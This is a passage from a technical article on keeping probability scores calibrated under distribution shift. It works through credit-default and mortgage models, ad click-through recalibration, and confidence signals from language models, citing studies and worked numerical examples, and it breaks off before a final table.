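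The theorem is about whether a score stays calibrated under every covariate shift. An insufficient score can still stay calibrated under a particular shift, for example if the mix of groups at each score stays the same.

Sufficiency and calibration are different properties. A score that is always too high can be sufficient if a correction can recover each case's true probability from it, while the value of 0.88 in the example is calibrated but not sufficient. A model that states 90% confidence on every answer is the extreme case of insufficiency. Its calibration curve has only one point, at the model's overall accuracy, so any covariate shift that changes that accuracy makes the correction wrong.

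Sorting cases into grades can also destroy sufficiency. In one of Tasche's examples, a single input is normally distributed around 1.5 for cases with outcome 1 and around 0 for the others, and the base rate is 30%. Later the input averages 2.5, while the chance of outcome 1 at each value of the input stays the same. Averaging these chances over the new inputs gives a base rate of 76%. If an analyst instead sorts the cases into two grades, above and below 0.75, and assumes that the old rates of 59% and 11% still hold, the estimate is only 56%, because cases in the upper grade now lie further above the cut-off than before. No other cut-off raises the estimate above about 65%. Lenders' rating grades can fail in the same way, though less severely, because lenders use more grades.

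Tasche's later paper on recalibration applies the same condition to the period of use. He finds that a function of the old default probability can give every borrower the right new probability only if the old probability is as informative about the outcome *in the new period* as all the inputs together. This condition fails if, for example, a rise in interest rates hurts only borrowers with variable-rate debts, because no function of the old probability can separate them from fixed-rate borrowers who had the same one. A lender can still refit the correction to get the right average across the two groups, but that average will depend on the share of borrowers in each.

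**Covariate shift with an insufficient score.** Under covariate shift, the old outcomes are still useful because each input has the same chance of outcome 1 as before. The analyst can weight each old case by its input's new frequency divided by its old frequency, and then refit the correction. For example, suppose 100 old answers have a score of 0.9, of which 80 are to easy tasks (76 correct) and 20 to hard ones (12 correct). To match the new mix of 30% easy and 70% hard tasks, each easy task gets a weight of 0.375 and each hard task a weight of 3.5. The weighted share of correct answers is then (76 × 0.375 + 12 × 3.5)/100 = 0.705, the correct value for the new mix.

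Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. The 20 hard tasks now carry 70% of the weight, and by a standard formula the 100 weighted answers give an estimate only about as precise as 39 unweighted ones would. If the old data contained no hard tasks, reweighting could not correct for their absence. The analyst also has to know the weights or estimate them well. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves calibration guarantees for both cases but calls the problem "hopeless" if the weights are unknown and can take any form.

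A correction can become invalid when the relation between scores and outcomes changes, or when the ranking changes. Suppose the success rate on hard tasks at a score of 0.9 falls from 60% to 40%, while the mix stays at 80% easy and 20% hard. The correct probability for that score then drops from 0.88 to 0.84. The analyst can't detect this from the old data and needs new outcomes.

A change in the mix alone can reverse a ranking, and no increasing correction can repair that. Suppose 84% of answers with a score of 0.8 are correct, both before and after the change. At 0.9, the share falls from 88% to 70.5%, so answers scored 0.9 are now less reliable than those scored 0.8. A correction that can decrease as well as increase would restore calibration, but anyone who still selects answers by their raw score would prefer the less reliable ones. Tasche suspects that the existence of a strictly increasing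 correction "might be less often true than one would hope".

### Why inputs alone cannot settle the matter

New inputs are available at once, whereas outcomes arrive late or cost money. In general, however, it is impossible to tell from the inputs alone which kind of drift has occurred.

In the earlier example, the model's share of high-score answers fell from 50% to 30%. Under covariate shift with a sufficient score, the success rates at the two scores stay at 90% and 50%. Under label shift, 64% of correct answers and 17% of wrong ones still get the high score, as they did before the change. With those rates fixed, 30% of all answers get the high score only if accuracy is now 28%.

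| | Before | After covariate shift | After label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-score answers correct | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Low-score answers correct | 50% | 50% | 14% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 62% | 28% |

The last two columns can have identical inputs and scores, yet one needs no correction and the other needs a large one. More unlabelled answers would only make the estimate of the 30% more precise.

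Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove this in general in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even if we know the old data and the new inputs perfectly, we can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if our assumptions about the drift fully determine $P_t(y\mid x)$. Their example uses two overlapping normal distributions whose proportions change. Covariate shift and label shift both fit the new inputs but imply different error rates for every classifier, so any method that estimates the error correctly under one assumption will be wrong under the other.

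Inputs alone can sometimes rule out label shift, but they can never rule out covariate shift, which allows any change in the inputs. For example, if 70% of the new answers had the high score, no accuracy would fit label shift, because even correct answers get the high score only 64% of the time.

Moreo shows how closely calibration is tied to two other problems that people try to solve without labels. One is *quantification*, estimating the base rate of an unlabelled set of cases, and the other is predicting a classifier's accuracy. A perfect method for any one of the three would solve the other two:

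- Calibrated probabilities average to the base rate, so a perfect calibrator is also a perfect quantifier.
- A perfect quantifier, applied to just the cases with a score of 0.9, gives the correct value for that score. Repeating this for every score gives the whole calibration curve.
- Among the cases that a classifier labels 1, its accuracy is the share with outcome 1. Among those it labels 0, its accuracy is the share with outcome 0. So a perfect accuracy predictor reveals the base rate, and perfect calibration within each of the two sets reveals the accuracy.

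These proofs are about ideal methods and do not show that one exists. In practice, anyone who offers to recalibrate a model without labels is also offering to estimate the base rate without labels, and needs an assumption strong enough for both.

Assuming only that *some* part of the relation is stable does not help much. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example with two features, only one of which is the right basis for predictions on the new data. No amount of old labelled data and new unlabelled data can reveal which one, because the two possibilities differ only in how the new cases are labelled. More specific assumptions can be enough. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) proves that unlabelled inputs determine the new distribution if, among other conditions, the same function from a restricted family rescales the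 input distribution of every class.

A method without labels can play safe, but its results may be less useful. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) show this in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* for *prediction sets*, which are lists of possible answers that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, here separately for each class. Listing every answer always meets the target but is useless. Han and colleagues construct two futures with identical inputs. In the first, a certain class occurs only in one region of the inputs, and in the second it also occurs in another region. A method without labels has to behave the same way in both futures. To be safe in the second, it must list the class in both regions, which makes its lists longer than necessary in the first. Similarly, a lender that plays safe without outcomes will set probabilities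 that are more cautious than necessary if the worse future does not occur.

### Multicalibration

If the analyst can tell easy tasks from hard ones, a simple way to protect against changes in their mix is to correct each group separately. A score of 0.9 can be corrected to 0.95 for easy tasks and 0.60 for hard ones, and both values stay right whether the mix is 80/20, 30/70 or anything else. But in practice there may be many relevant groups (by subject, language or prompt length, for example), they may overlap, and the analyst may not know which will grow.

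*Multicalibration* extends the idea to a large collection of overlapping groups. In the definition given by Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, a predictor $f$ is multicalibrated if

$$E\bigl[h(x)\,(y-f(x))\mid f(x)\bigr]=0$$

for every function $h$ in a chosen collection. If $h$ is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the condition means that $f$ is calibrated within the group. But $h$ can also be a weight that counts some cases more than others, and this is the link to covariate shift. Under covariate shift, the new period is a reweighted version of the old one, with weights $w(x)=p_t(x)/p_0(x)$, so

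$$E_t[y-f(x)]=E_0[w(x)\,(y-f(x))]$$

If $w$ is in the collection, the right-hand side is zero, so the predictions are also right on average in the new period. The same argument works at each predicted value, so $f$ stays calibrated. The analyst needs no data from the new period, not even inputs. Unlike the corrections discussed so far, $f$ uses the input as well as the score, so it can give different probabilities to cases with the same score and change how cases are ranked.

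Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, build such predictors by boosting. Their algorithm starts from an existing model, searches the collection for a function on which the predictions are biased, adjusts the predictions to reduce that bias, and repeats until no bias exceeds a tolerance $\alpha$. Their weaker condition requires the predictions to be right on average for each $h$, but not at each predicted value. Under this condition, they prove that the error in a new population's estimated base rate is at most that of the best reweighting estimate from a chosen family, plus $\alpha$, plus a term for how badly the family describes the actual shift. All of this assumes that $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same.

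Kim and colleagues tested multicalibration on 15-year mortality in two US health surveys. The source survey had 20,050 adults, 27.7% of whom died within 15 years. The target survey had a different mix of people, and 17.6% of them died. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on the source survey missed the target survey's overall death rate by 1.1 percentage points, and multicalibration cut this error to 0.5 points. It also reduced the error in 11 of 12 subgroups defined by sex, age or ethnicity, but raised it from 0.5 to 2.2 points for people aged 75 and over. The experiment compared average predictions with average mortality, so it is weaker evidence about calibration at each score.

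A second experiment, with survey data on voting, shows that errors can become large if the collection doesn't fit the shift. Kim and colleagues created artificial shifts of increasing strength, some following a logistic formula and some a decision tree. Errors stayed low overall when the algorithm searched for bias with ridge regression, a form of linear regression. When it searched with decision trees, they stayed low under the tree-shaped shift but became large under the logistic ones. *HappyMap* (2023) notes that, without data from the new population, the analyst has to pick a family of weights that, "it is hoped", includes the relevant ones.

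*Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) extends the theory to more general conditions. Its bound also grows with the distance between the true weights and the nearest function in the collection. Under this bound, if the new period consists only of a group that made up 5% of the old data, the tolerance is multiplied by twenty, so a tolerance of half a percentage point allows an error of 10 points. Halving the tolerance takes about four times as much data.

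Researchers disagree somewhat about whether multicalibration reduces accuracy. Kim and colleagues write that it involves no trade-off, because perfect predictions are multicalibrated. In Ye and Li's simulations, more groups and finer score bands improved calibration but could slightly raise the squared error, especially when few cases were left in each cell. Both can be true, since Kim and colleagues' argument is about an ideal predictor and Ye and Li's result is about limited data. Even so, the multicalibrated predictors had no higher squared error than the models they started from, provided the boosting stopped early enough.

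Multicalibration over groups of inputs cannot protect against a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs, so Wu and colleagues let $h$ depend on the outcome as well. If the collection contains the ratio $p_t(x,y)/p_0(x,y)$ for every period of interest, no correction of $f$ can noticeably lower its squared error in any of them, which amounts to stable conditional calibration across those periods. A lender with outcomes from several past years could compute these ratios and look for a predictor that is calibrated in each year. The guarantee would cover any mixture of those years, but it would not cover a recession unlike all of them.

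A useful predictor of this kind may not exist. For groups of inputs, the true $P(y\mid x)$ always meets the condition, but once $h$ can depend on the outcome, no predictor is guaranteed to meet it. If borrowers with variable-rate debts default at 5% in one year and 8% in another, no single probability for that group is right in both. The lender can look for a predictor that ignores the type of debt, but its probabilities will be stable only if the relation between the remaining features and default has not changed.

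## Does last period's correction work in the next period?

A correction fitted in one period usually works in the next, but not reliably. Testing this takes dated records from three consecutive periods, one to train the model, one to fit the correction and one to test it. In the few studies with this design, the correction reduced the error in between half and nine tenths of cases, and often increased it in the rest. The largest errors come from US mortgages, where default rates rose faster than lenders could observe the outcomes.

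### LendingClub with hindsight

Shoeibi and colleagues trained three types of model on 134,804 LendingClub loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 from 2016. Their intercept shift used the 2016 default rate itself rather than the rate from an intermediate period. It cut the ECE from 0.071–0.081 to 0.005–0.029.

Much of this improvement follows arithmetically from matching the average prediction to the new base rate. The ECE can't be smaller than the gap between the two, and the base rate had risen by 7.7 percentage points, from 15.6% to 23.3%. Matching the average closes that gap but doesn't necessarily remove other calibration errors. Little error remained afterwards, so the calibration curve had roughly kept its shape. If a lender had instead matched the average to a forecast default rate of 20%, its average prediction would have been 3.3 points too low and its ECE at least 0.033.

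The intercept shift is one of five checks in an audit to determine what kind of drift has occurred. Shoeibi and colleagues fixed the checks, the thresholds and the rules for reading them before looking at any results.

1. Does the old model still rank and predict well? The AUC was low from the start, between 0.61 and 0.65 on held-out 2013 loans, and it was slightly higher on the 2016 loans. The Brier score worsened by almost 0.05, but this says little about the model. Even someone who always predicted the correct default rate would have seen their Brier score rise from 0.132 to 0.179, because outcomes are harder to predict when the default rate is closer to 50%.
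2. Would a new model rank much better? If the relation between inputs and default had changed a lot, a model trained on 2016 loans should beat the old one on other 2016 loans. Its AUC was only 0.008 to 0.016 higher. Shoeibi and colleagues call this difference the *oracle gap*.
3. Does an intercept shift remove most of the miscalibration? It removed 64% to 93% of the ECE.
4. Does each feature, taken alone, predict default as strongly as before? For numeric features, the change was about 2.5 times what random splits of the data produce, slightly above the limit of 2 for "low" instability. Categorical features stayed below the limit.
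5. Would the audit notice a real change? To find out, Shoeibi and colleagues planted one. They relabelled 5%, 15% or 30% of the 2016 loans by a fixed rule based on the borrower's debt and credit score, which changed 1.5%, 4.6% or 9.2% of the outcomes. The oracle gap grew each time, but it rose clearly above the real one only for the strongest change, and only for random forests.

Seven rules turn these results into a diagnosis, and more than one can apply:

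| Rule | Pattern | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stable AUC, small oracle gap, stable features | No evidence of a strong change in the relation between inputs and default |
| B | Poor calibration that an intercept shift mostly repairs | The base rate is the main problem, and the ranking is fine |
| C | Stable AUC, but a large oracle gap or unstable features | The relation may have changed in places, while overlapping features preserve the ranking |
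| D | Poor calibration even after the shift, and a large oracle gap | Both the base rate and the relation may have changed |
| E | No response to medium or strong planted changes | The audit can't support strong claims about drift |
| F | A response to strong planted changes only | The audit may miss subtle drift |
| G | Stable results throughout, and a working response to planted changes | Limited evidence of harmful drift |

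Shoeibi and colleagues judge that the LendingClub results are closest to rule F and that rule B describes the change from 2013 to 2016. They also ran the audit within 2013, from debt-consolidation loans to credit-card loans. The default rate was 16.4% for the first group and 13.2% for the second, and the results looked like rule A. The diagnosis didn't change when they tried nearby thresholds. Under rule F, however, the diagnosis is weak evidence of stability, because the audit could have missed a change that altered one outcome in twenty.

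A more basic problem is that the public release leaves out loans that were neither repaid nor written off when the records ended. This can make the default rate appear to rise when it hasn't. Suppose 160 of 1,000 loans end in default, and that by the cut-off date all 160 have defaulted but only 520 of the other 840 have been repaid. The release then contains 680 loans and shows a default rate of 23.5% instead of 16%. If the missing borrowers are a random sample of those who repay, the result is exactly label shift, with a stable ranking and an error that an intercept shift corrects. The audit found this same pattern, but the release contains neither the loans' terms nor the cut-off date, so Shoeibi and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise is real.

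### Corrections fitted first and tested later

In an older benchmark, *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling*, Fonseca and Lopes (2017) collected 18 datasets of consumer loans from banks, other lenders and online platforms. They sorted each dataset by date, trained on the first 60%, fitted a correction on the next 20% and tested it on the last 20%. The median default rate was about 6%, and most datasets had tens of thousands of loans, so a typical correction was fitted to data with a few hundred defaults.

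Isotonic regression did best. It lowered the Brier score of logistic regression on more than three quarters of the datasets, sometimes by a lot, whereas Platt scaling barely improved logistic regression on average. For random forests and gradient boosting (two methods that combine many decision trees), Platt scaling usually helped but made results worse in about a quarter of cases.

The benchmark by Fonseca and Lopes probably overstates the advantage of isotonic regression. They describe Platt scaling as a sigmoid applied to the model's output. If that output was the probability itself, they used the version that can't leave well-calibrated probabilities unchanged and has the most trouble with small ones, which are the norm at a 6% default rate. The benchmark also tests only one correction per dataset, so it can't show how a correction's accuracy changes over time or whether yearly refits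 would help. Some of the datasets cover just a few weeks, which is hardly enough time for borrowers to change. Fonseca and Lopes both worked for a company that sold credit-scoring software, though I see no obvious way this would favour one correction over the other.

Results from drug research are less encouraging. In *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data*, Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues (2025) used records from 15 laboratory tests at AstraZeneca to train models that predict whether a new compound will have a desired property. They divided each test's history into five periods, trained on three, fitted Platt scaling or a method based on isotonic regression on the fourth, and evaluated the results on the fifth. At least one of the two corrections improved the calibration of their best general-purpose model for 8 of the 15 tests.

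The gains tended to be smaller in tests where the compounds differed more between the fourth and fifth periods. Some of the tests belong to a single research project, in which chemists try one family of similar molecules and then move on to another. These tests had the largest shifts, both in the compounds and in the share with the desired property. The shift in compounds is easy to measure before any outcomes arrive, so it would be a useful warning sign, but 15 tests are too few to set a threshold for it.

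In *Split the Labor*, Wu (2026) applied isotonic regression to a model that forecasts whether open cases will end in success or failure. The correction, fitted on the training period, lowered average precision in a later period by 0.009. Wu attributes the drop to a change in the base rate, but average precision measures ranking, and an increasing correction can't reorder cases even when the base rate changes. The ties that isotonic regression creates are a more likely cause. Wu did not report the ECE or try a correction fitted on a more recent period, and acknowledges that the result covers only one method fitted in one way.

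### When lenders change what a score means

In the years before the financial crisis, the same credit score came to mean a higher risk. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, attribute part of this change to securitization, in which lenders sell their loans to investors. Lenders securitized about 35% of US subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) in 1997–2000 and about 70% afterwards.

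Investors can check a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, but not what a loan officer learned in an interview, for example that the borrower may soon lose their job. A lender that keeps its loans has a reason to collect such information, but a lender that sells them gets the same price whether or not it collects it.

Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same credit score, and 100 of them would default. If the lender spots and rejects 60 of those 100 through interviews, 40 of the 940 approved borrowers default, or 4.3%. If the lender stops interviewing, the default rate rises to 10%, although the applicants and their scores have not changed.

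Interest rates suggest that lenders did stop. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, so anything else a lender might have known could explain less of the variation. In the published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), Rajan, Seru and Vig stress that lenders also had a reason to pick loans that looked good on the reported characteristics, even if the unreported ones were worse.

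To see what this did to default models, Rajan and colleagues fitted one to loans from 1997–2000 and used it to predict defaults within two years on later loans. It predicted too few every year, and the gap widened. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, and the model had predicted about 6%. They then refitted the model on all loans up to the year before the one being predicted, and finally also gave it the change in house prices over the two years *after* each loan. The table shows by how many percentage points each version underpredicted the default rate:

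| Loans made in | Model from 1997–2000 | Refitted on all earlier years | Refitted, with later house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Even the refitted model had the advantage of data that no lender could have had at the time. Its training data for the 2006 predictions included loans from 2005, whose two-year outcomes were not complete until the end of 2007.

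Falling house prices therefore explain only about half of the refitted model's error. They don't explain the errors on loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices were still rising. As a control, Rajan and colleagues used earlier loans with little paperwork about the borrower's income to predict defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitization took off, and the average error was close to zero. From 2003 on, errors were larger for loans with little paperwork than for fully documented ones, as one would expect if interviews had been making up for the missing documents.

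A correction fitted on the previous year would have been too small each time, because the gap kept growing. It also couldn't have restored the information the scores had lost about who would default. A measure of how well the predictions explain defaults fell from 7% in the original data to about 3% for loans from 2001 and 1% for loans from 2006.

Securitization can't be the whole explanation. In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) trained models on mortgages from each year between 2004 and 2016 and tested them on all the other years. Their records come from a database that covers 37% to 70% of the US mortgage market, depending on the year, and include loans that lenders kept. Private securitization almost vanished after 2008, but the models kept failing. A model trained on 2009 loans overpredicted defaults on 2015 purchase loans by 42%, even when it was given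 the actual later house prices, unemployment and interest rates. Random forests were usually less accurate than logistic regression.

Kiefer and Mayock's explanation is that how the usual inputs affect default depends on later events. A borrower who made no down payment is in trouble if house prices fall but may be fine if they rise. In the 2007 data, such borrowers were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than borrowers with loans below 60% of the house's value. In the 2016 data, the difference for purchase loans was 0.9 points. The overall default rate also fell, but only by a factor of 6.5, so shifting the intercept would not turn one model into the other.

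The two explanations are compatible, and a lender would have had the same problem under either. Consider purchase loans in 2006 and 2007:

- The default rate rose from 8.6% to 11.8%. A model trained on the 2006 loans underpredicted the 2007 defaults by 37%, which means it predicted about 7.4%. On paper, the new borrowers looked slightly safer than the old ones.
- In January 2007, the latest full year of loans with complete two-year outcomes was 2004, with a default rate of 3.5%. A lender that recalibrated to that rate would have expected less than a third of the defaults that followed.

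The errors were much smaller in calmer times. A model trained on 2012 purchase loans gave predictions for 2013 to 2016 that ranged from 5% too high to 20% too low. Training on a mix of good and bad years generally made logistic regression more stable, but did little for random forests.

### Would faster outcomes solve the problem?

Advertisers learn within hours whether someone clicked an ad, so they can refit a correction every day. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, tested daily refitting on 40.4 million ad displays from ten days in October 2014, 17% of which led to a click. Liu trained three models (a logistic regression and two neural networks) on five days of data and tested them on each of the next four days, then moved both periods forward by one day and repeated the process. For each test day, Liu fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression to data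 from the preceding six hours, giving 48 corrections in total, and repeated the whole experiment with three random seeds.

The best correction cut the ECE by 61%, from 0.0098 to 0.0038. But in each of the three runs, between 14 and 17 of the 48 corrections raised the ECE. The largest increase was from 0.0054 to 0.0112.

A shortage of data can't easily explain this, because each correction used at least 620,000 ad displays and Platt scaling has only two parameters to estimate. Instead, the six hours were a poor guide to the next day. On the evening before the largest increase, the model's predicted click rate was 0.71 percentage points too low, so the correction raised its predictions. The next day, the uncorrected predictions were already 0.31 points too high, and adding 0.71 points left them about 1 point too high.

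A correction can make predictions worse even when the error stays in the same direction. In another case, the model's predictions were 1.34 points too low one evening but only 0.58 points too low the next day, so the correction based on the evening's error overshot.

Liu tested this explanation with a simple rule that predicts harm whenever removing the evening's average error would increase the next day's average error. In the main run, the rule classified 42 of the 48 corrections correctly, compared with 32 for always predicting no harm. In the other two runs it got 46 (against 34) and 33 (against 31). The explanation therefore works well in two runs, but in the third the rule is barely more accurate than always predicting no harm.

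**Longer spans.** A longer fitting period helped, up to a point. The table leaves out the first test day, because there a longer span would cut into the test data, which leaves 36 corrections per run:

| Fitting data | Median ad displays | Harmful corrections in the three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.09 million | 15, 15, 18 |
| 3 hours | 0.28 million | 16, 16, 20 |
| 6 hours | 0.74 million | 13, 14, 17 |
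| 12 hours | 1.86 million | 4, 5, 3 |
| 12 hours, sampled down to the 1-hour size | 0.09 million | 4, 7, 4 |
| 24 hours | 3.83 million | 9, 11, 11 |

The sampled version used 5% of the data from the 12 hours but kept 88% of the improvement over using one hour of data, so where the data came from evidently mattered more than how much there was.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose each hour has its own average error, which varies independently from hour to hour with a standard deviation of $\tau$. If an analyst estimates the day's average error from $n$ ad displays spread evenly over $h$ hours, the variance of the estimate is roughly

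$$\frac{\tau^2}{h}+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

where $p$ is the click rate. With $\tau$ at 1 percentage point and 93,000 displays from a single hour, the standard error is about 1 point, nearly all of it from the first term. More displays from the same hour would barely reduce it. Spreading the same 93,000 displays over 12 hours brings it down to about 0.3 points. The European rule that gives each year's default rate equal weight, however many borrowers the bank had, makes sense for the same reason. A million loans from one year still show only one state of the economy.

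This can't be the full explanation, because corrections fitted on 24 hours of data did not beat those fitted on 12. The extra hours ran from midnight to noon, and corrections fitted on those hours alone tended to do harm. Afternoon hours worked much better than evening ones. The time of day may act like the hidden groups behind a score, since the mix of users and sites may differ at night. But the afternoon data were also older and more plentiful than the evening data, and Liu could not separate these effects.

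**Predicting harm in advance.** The rule about average errors needs the next day's clicks, so it is no use for deciding whether to apply a correction. Liu looked for a signal that is available beforehand and tried the model's ECE in the six hours of fitting data. The idea is to apply isotonic regression only if the recent ECE is above a threshold. Liu chose the threshold on the first set of test days and then applied it unchanged to the second. These are the average ECEs on the test days:

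| Policy | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Never correct | 0.0076 | 0.0083 |
| Always use isotonic regression | 0.0064 | 0.0081 |
| Always use Platt scaling | 0.0074 | 0.0075 |
| Use isotonic regression if recent ECE is above 0.0061 | 0.0063 | 0.0082 |

The threshold gave no benefit on the second set. Recent ECE was only weakly related to the next day's, with a correlation of about 0.39. Isotonic regression was better on the first set and Platt scaling on the second, so choosing between them from the first set's results would have led to the worse correction on the second. Liu also tried four thresholds based on the direction or size of the recent average error. Two of them beat always using isotonic regression on both sets, but by no more than 0.0004, which is within the variation between runs.

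All these errors are small. The ad models' ECE was around 0.01 before correction, compared with 0.07 to 0.08 for the LendingClub models. In a simulated ad auction, the corrections changed profits by between −0.21% and +0.26%. When predictions are off by less than a percentage point, a correction fitted to a sample that is off by a point can easily do more harm than good. The same correction would still remove most of a seven-point error. The share of harmful corrections in Liu's study is therefore a better guide to routine recalibration of a model that was already nearly right, and shouldn't be taken as an estimate for lenders after a large change in default rates.

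## How does language-model confidence differ from a credit score?

A credit-default model predicts the same event every year, using fields on a form that the lender designed. With a language model, both the event being predicted and the inputs can change between fitting and use.

| | Default model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What it scores | A borrower | An answer that the model itself wrote |
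| Outcome 1 | Default within a fixed window | A correct answer, under a rule that someone has to choose |
| Inputs | Fields the lender selects | Text that users and developers write |
| Wait for the outcome | A year or more | Seconds if there is a reference answer, much longer if an expert has to check |
| Who changes the model | The lender | Often an outside provider, sometimes without notice |

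Replacing a credit-scoring model doesn't change the borrower being scored. But a language model produces both the answer and the confidence score, so a new version can change both whether the answer is correct and the score it receives.

It isn't clear that a language model's stated confidence refers to the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) supplied answers to five open models and had the models write only the probability that each answer was correct. On average, the models gave the reference answer only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. In 46% of pairs both answers got the same confidence, and in 22% the wrong answer got more. On trivia questions, spelling mattered more than correctness. Writing a correct answer in its standard form instead of a listed alternative raised confidence by 11.4 points, and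 the alternative form got slightly less confidence than the wrong answer.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to show that the usual measures can miss this problem. A score based only on how hard each question was, ignoring the answer, had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUC of 0.83. Such a score could still help a company decide which questions to send to a human, but it could not help the company choose between two answers to the same question.

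### Four ways to obtain a confidence

**Token probabilities.** A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. For an answer with $n$ tokens, a common score is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

$$s=\exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Bigr)$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and their geometric mean is 0.71. Every extra token lowers the product, so it would penalise long answers. The geometric mean avoids this, but it is not the probability of any event.

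For multiple-choice questions, *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) uses only the probabilities of the four answer letters and rescales them to add up to 1. If the letters have probabilities of 0.60, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, the confidence in the first answer is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75.

Token probabilities measure how likely a particular wording is, not how likely the answer is to be right. A model that always names Canberra as Australia's capital may still divide its probability between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra".

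**A stated number.** The prompt asks the model to write its confidence next to the answer, for example as a percentage.

A **self-check**, also called P(True), prompts the model to label its own answer "True" or "False". The score is the probability the model assigns to the token "True", usually rescaled so that the probabilities of "True" and "False" add up to 1.

To measure **agreement between samples**, the analyst asks the same question several more times, with some randomness in the generation, and calculates the fraction of new answers that match the first. With three extra samples, the score can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. The analyst can also group the samples by meaning and measure how widely they are spread over the groups. This related measure, called *semantic entropy*, isn't on a probability scale.

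Anyone who runs an open model can compute all four signals. A text-only interface doesn't provide token probabilities, so the self-check becomes a second number that the model states. Shen calls stated confidence the only signal available through such an interface, but agreement between answers also works there if the user is willing to pay for the extra answers.

Some interfaces give only partial access. Xia and colleagues could get token probabilities from GPT-4o for text it had generated but not for text they supplied, so they couldn't score one fixed answer under different prompts. When Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, they couldn't set the randomness of its samples, so the provider's default determined how much the samples could differ.

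Meyer and colleagues compared the three text-based signals on the same 99 trivia questions:

| Signal | DeepSeek Flash: ECE | AUC | Claude Sonnet 5: ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.029 | 0.956 | 0.048 | 0.937 |
| Self-check | 0.133 | 0.920 | 0.075 | 0.959 |
| Agreement (3 extra samples) | 0.064 | 0.765 | 0.144 | 0.790 |

One model made only nine errors and the other eight, so small differences in the table mean little. Still, the signals need different corrections. DeepSeek's self-check averaged 77.6%, although 90.9% of its answers were correct, while its stated confidence was close to its accuracy.

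Agreement also cannot reveal an error that the model repeats in every sample. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three extra samples repeated the mistake. These wrong answers have a score of 1, like most of the correct ones, so no correction of the score can separate them from correct answers with the same score.

### Saturation

Scores are *saturated* when nearly all of them are close to 1. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) often found saturation among the 30 open models they studied. It was strongest in instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests. Their token probabilities tended to be close to 1, and their stated confidence tended to be near the top of the scale. The ECE of their stated confidence averaged 0.287, compared with 0.191 for the corresponding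 base models.

In Shen's experiments, the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for all 22 model-task pairs, although accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because they were more accurate, while their stated confidence hardly changed.

Saturation makes a fitted correction fragile. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 graded answers, of which 950 have a score of 0.95 and are correct 80% of the time, and 50 have a score of 0.60 and are correct half the time. A correction fitted to these answers mostly replaces 0.95 with 0.80. If users start asking harder questions and only 65% of the high-score answers are correct, the corrected score will be 15 points too high for nearly every answer. The raw scores may not change at all. By contrast, in a loan portfolio spread over many grades, a riskier group of applicants would usually show up as a shift towards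 the worse grades.

The lower end of the correction is estimated from 50 answers, so its standard error is about 7 points, compared with 1.3 points at the upper end.

Platt scaling also has a problem with scores of exactly 1, which are common for stated confidence and agreement. Their log-odds are infinite, so the analyst has to cap the scores. A cap of 0.99 gives log-odds of 4.6, and a cap of 0.9999 gives 9.2. This arbitrary choice can change the fitted slope and therefore the corrected value of every other score.

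High scores can still be informative. Sonnet 5's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.937 on trivia, whereas the best of Shen's small models reached only 0.66, on grade-school science questions. But even when scores rank answers well, there may be few low scores from which to estimate the lower part of the curve.

### The same answer under different prompts

Kim and Kang's main experiment measured how much the wording of a prompt can change a score based on token probabilities. Five models answered questions from four datasets, which gives 20 combinations with 734 to 1,155 questions each. Kim and Kang then kept every answer and its grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they read off its token probabilities. In one condition this text was the bare question. In another it was the prompt that had produced the answer, which asks for a short guess and a probability.

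| Average over 20 combinations | Bare question | Original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Token score | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| AUC | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| ECE | 0.309 | 0.308 |

The two ECE values are nearly equal, but the errors are in opposite directions. The average score was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and above it in all 20 after the original prompt. The AUC also changed, so the prompt affected the ranking of the answers as well as the level of the scores, and no increasing correction can undo a change in ranking.

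Kim and Kang went on to fit corrections under one prompt and use them under the other, with the same model and the same answers. Adding the average loss they report to the score of a correction fitted under the right prompt gives these Brier scores:

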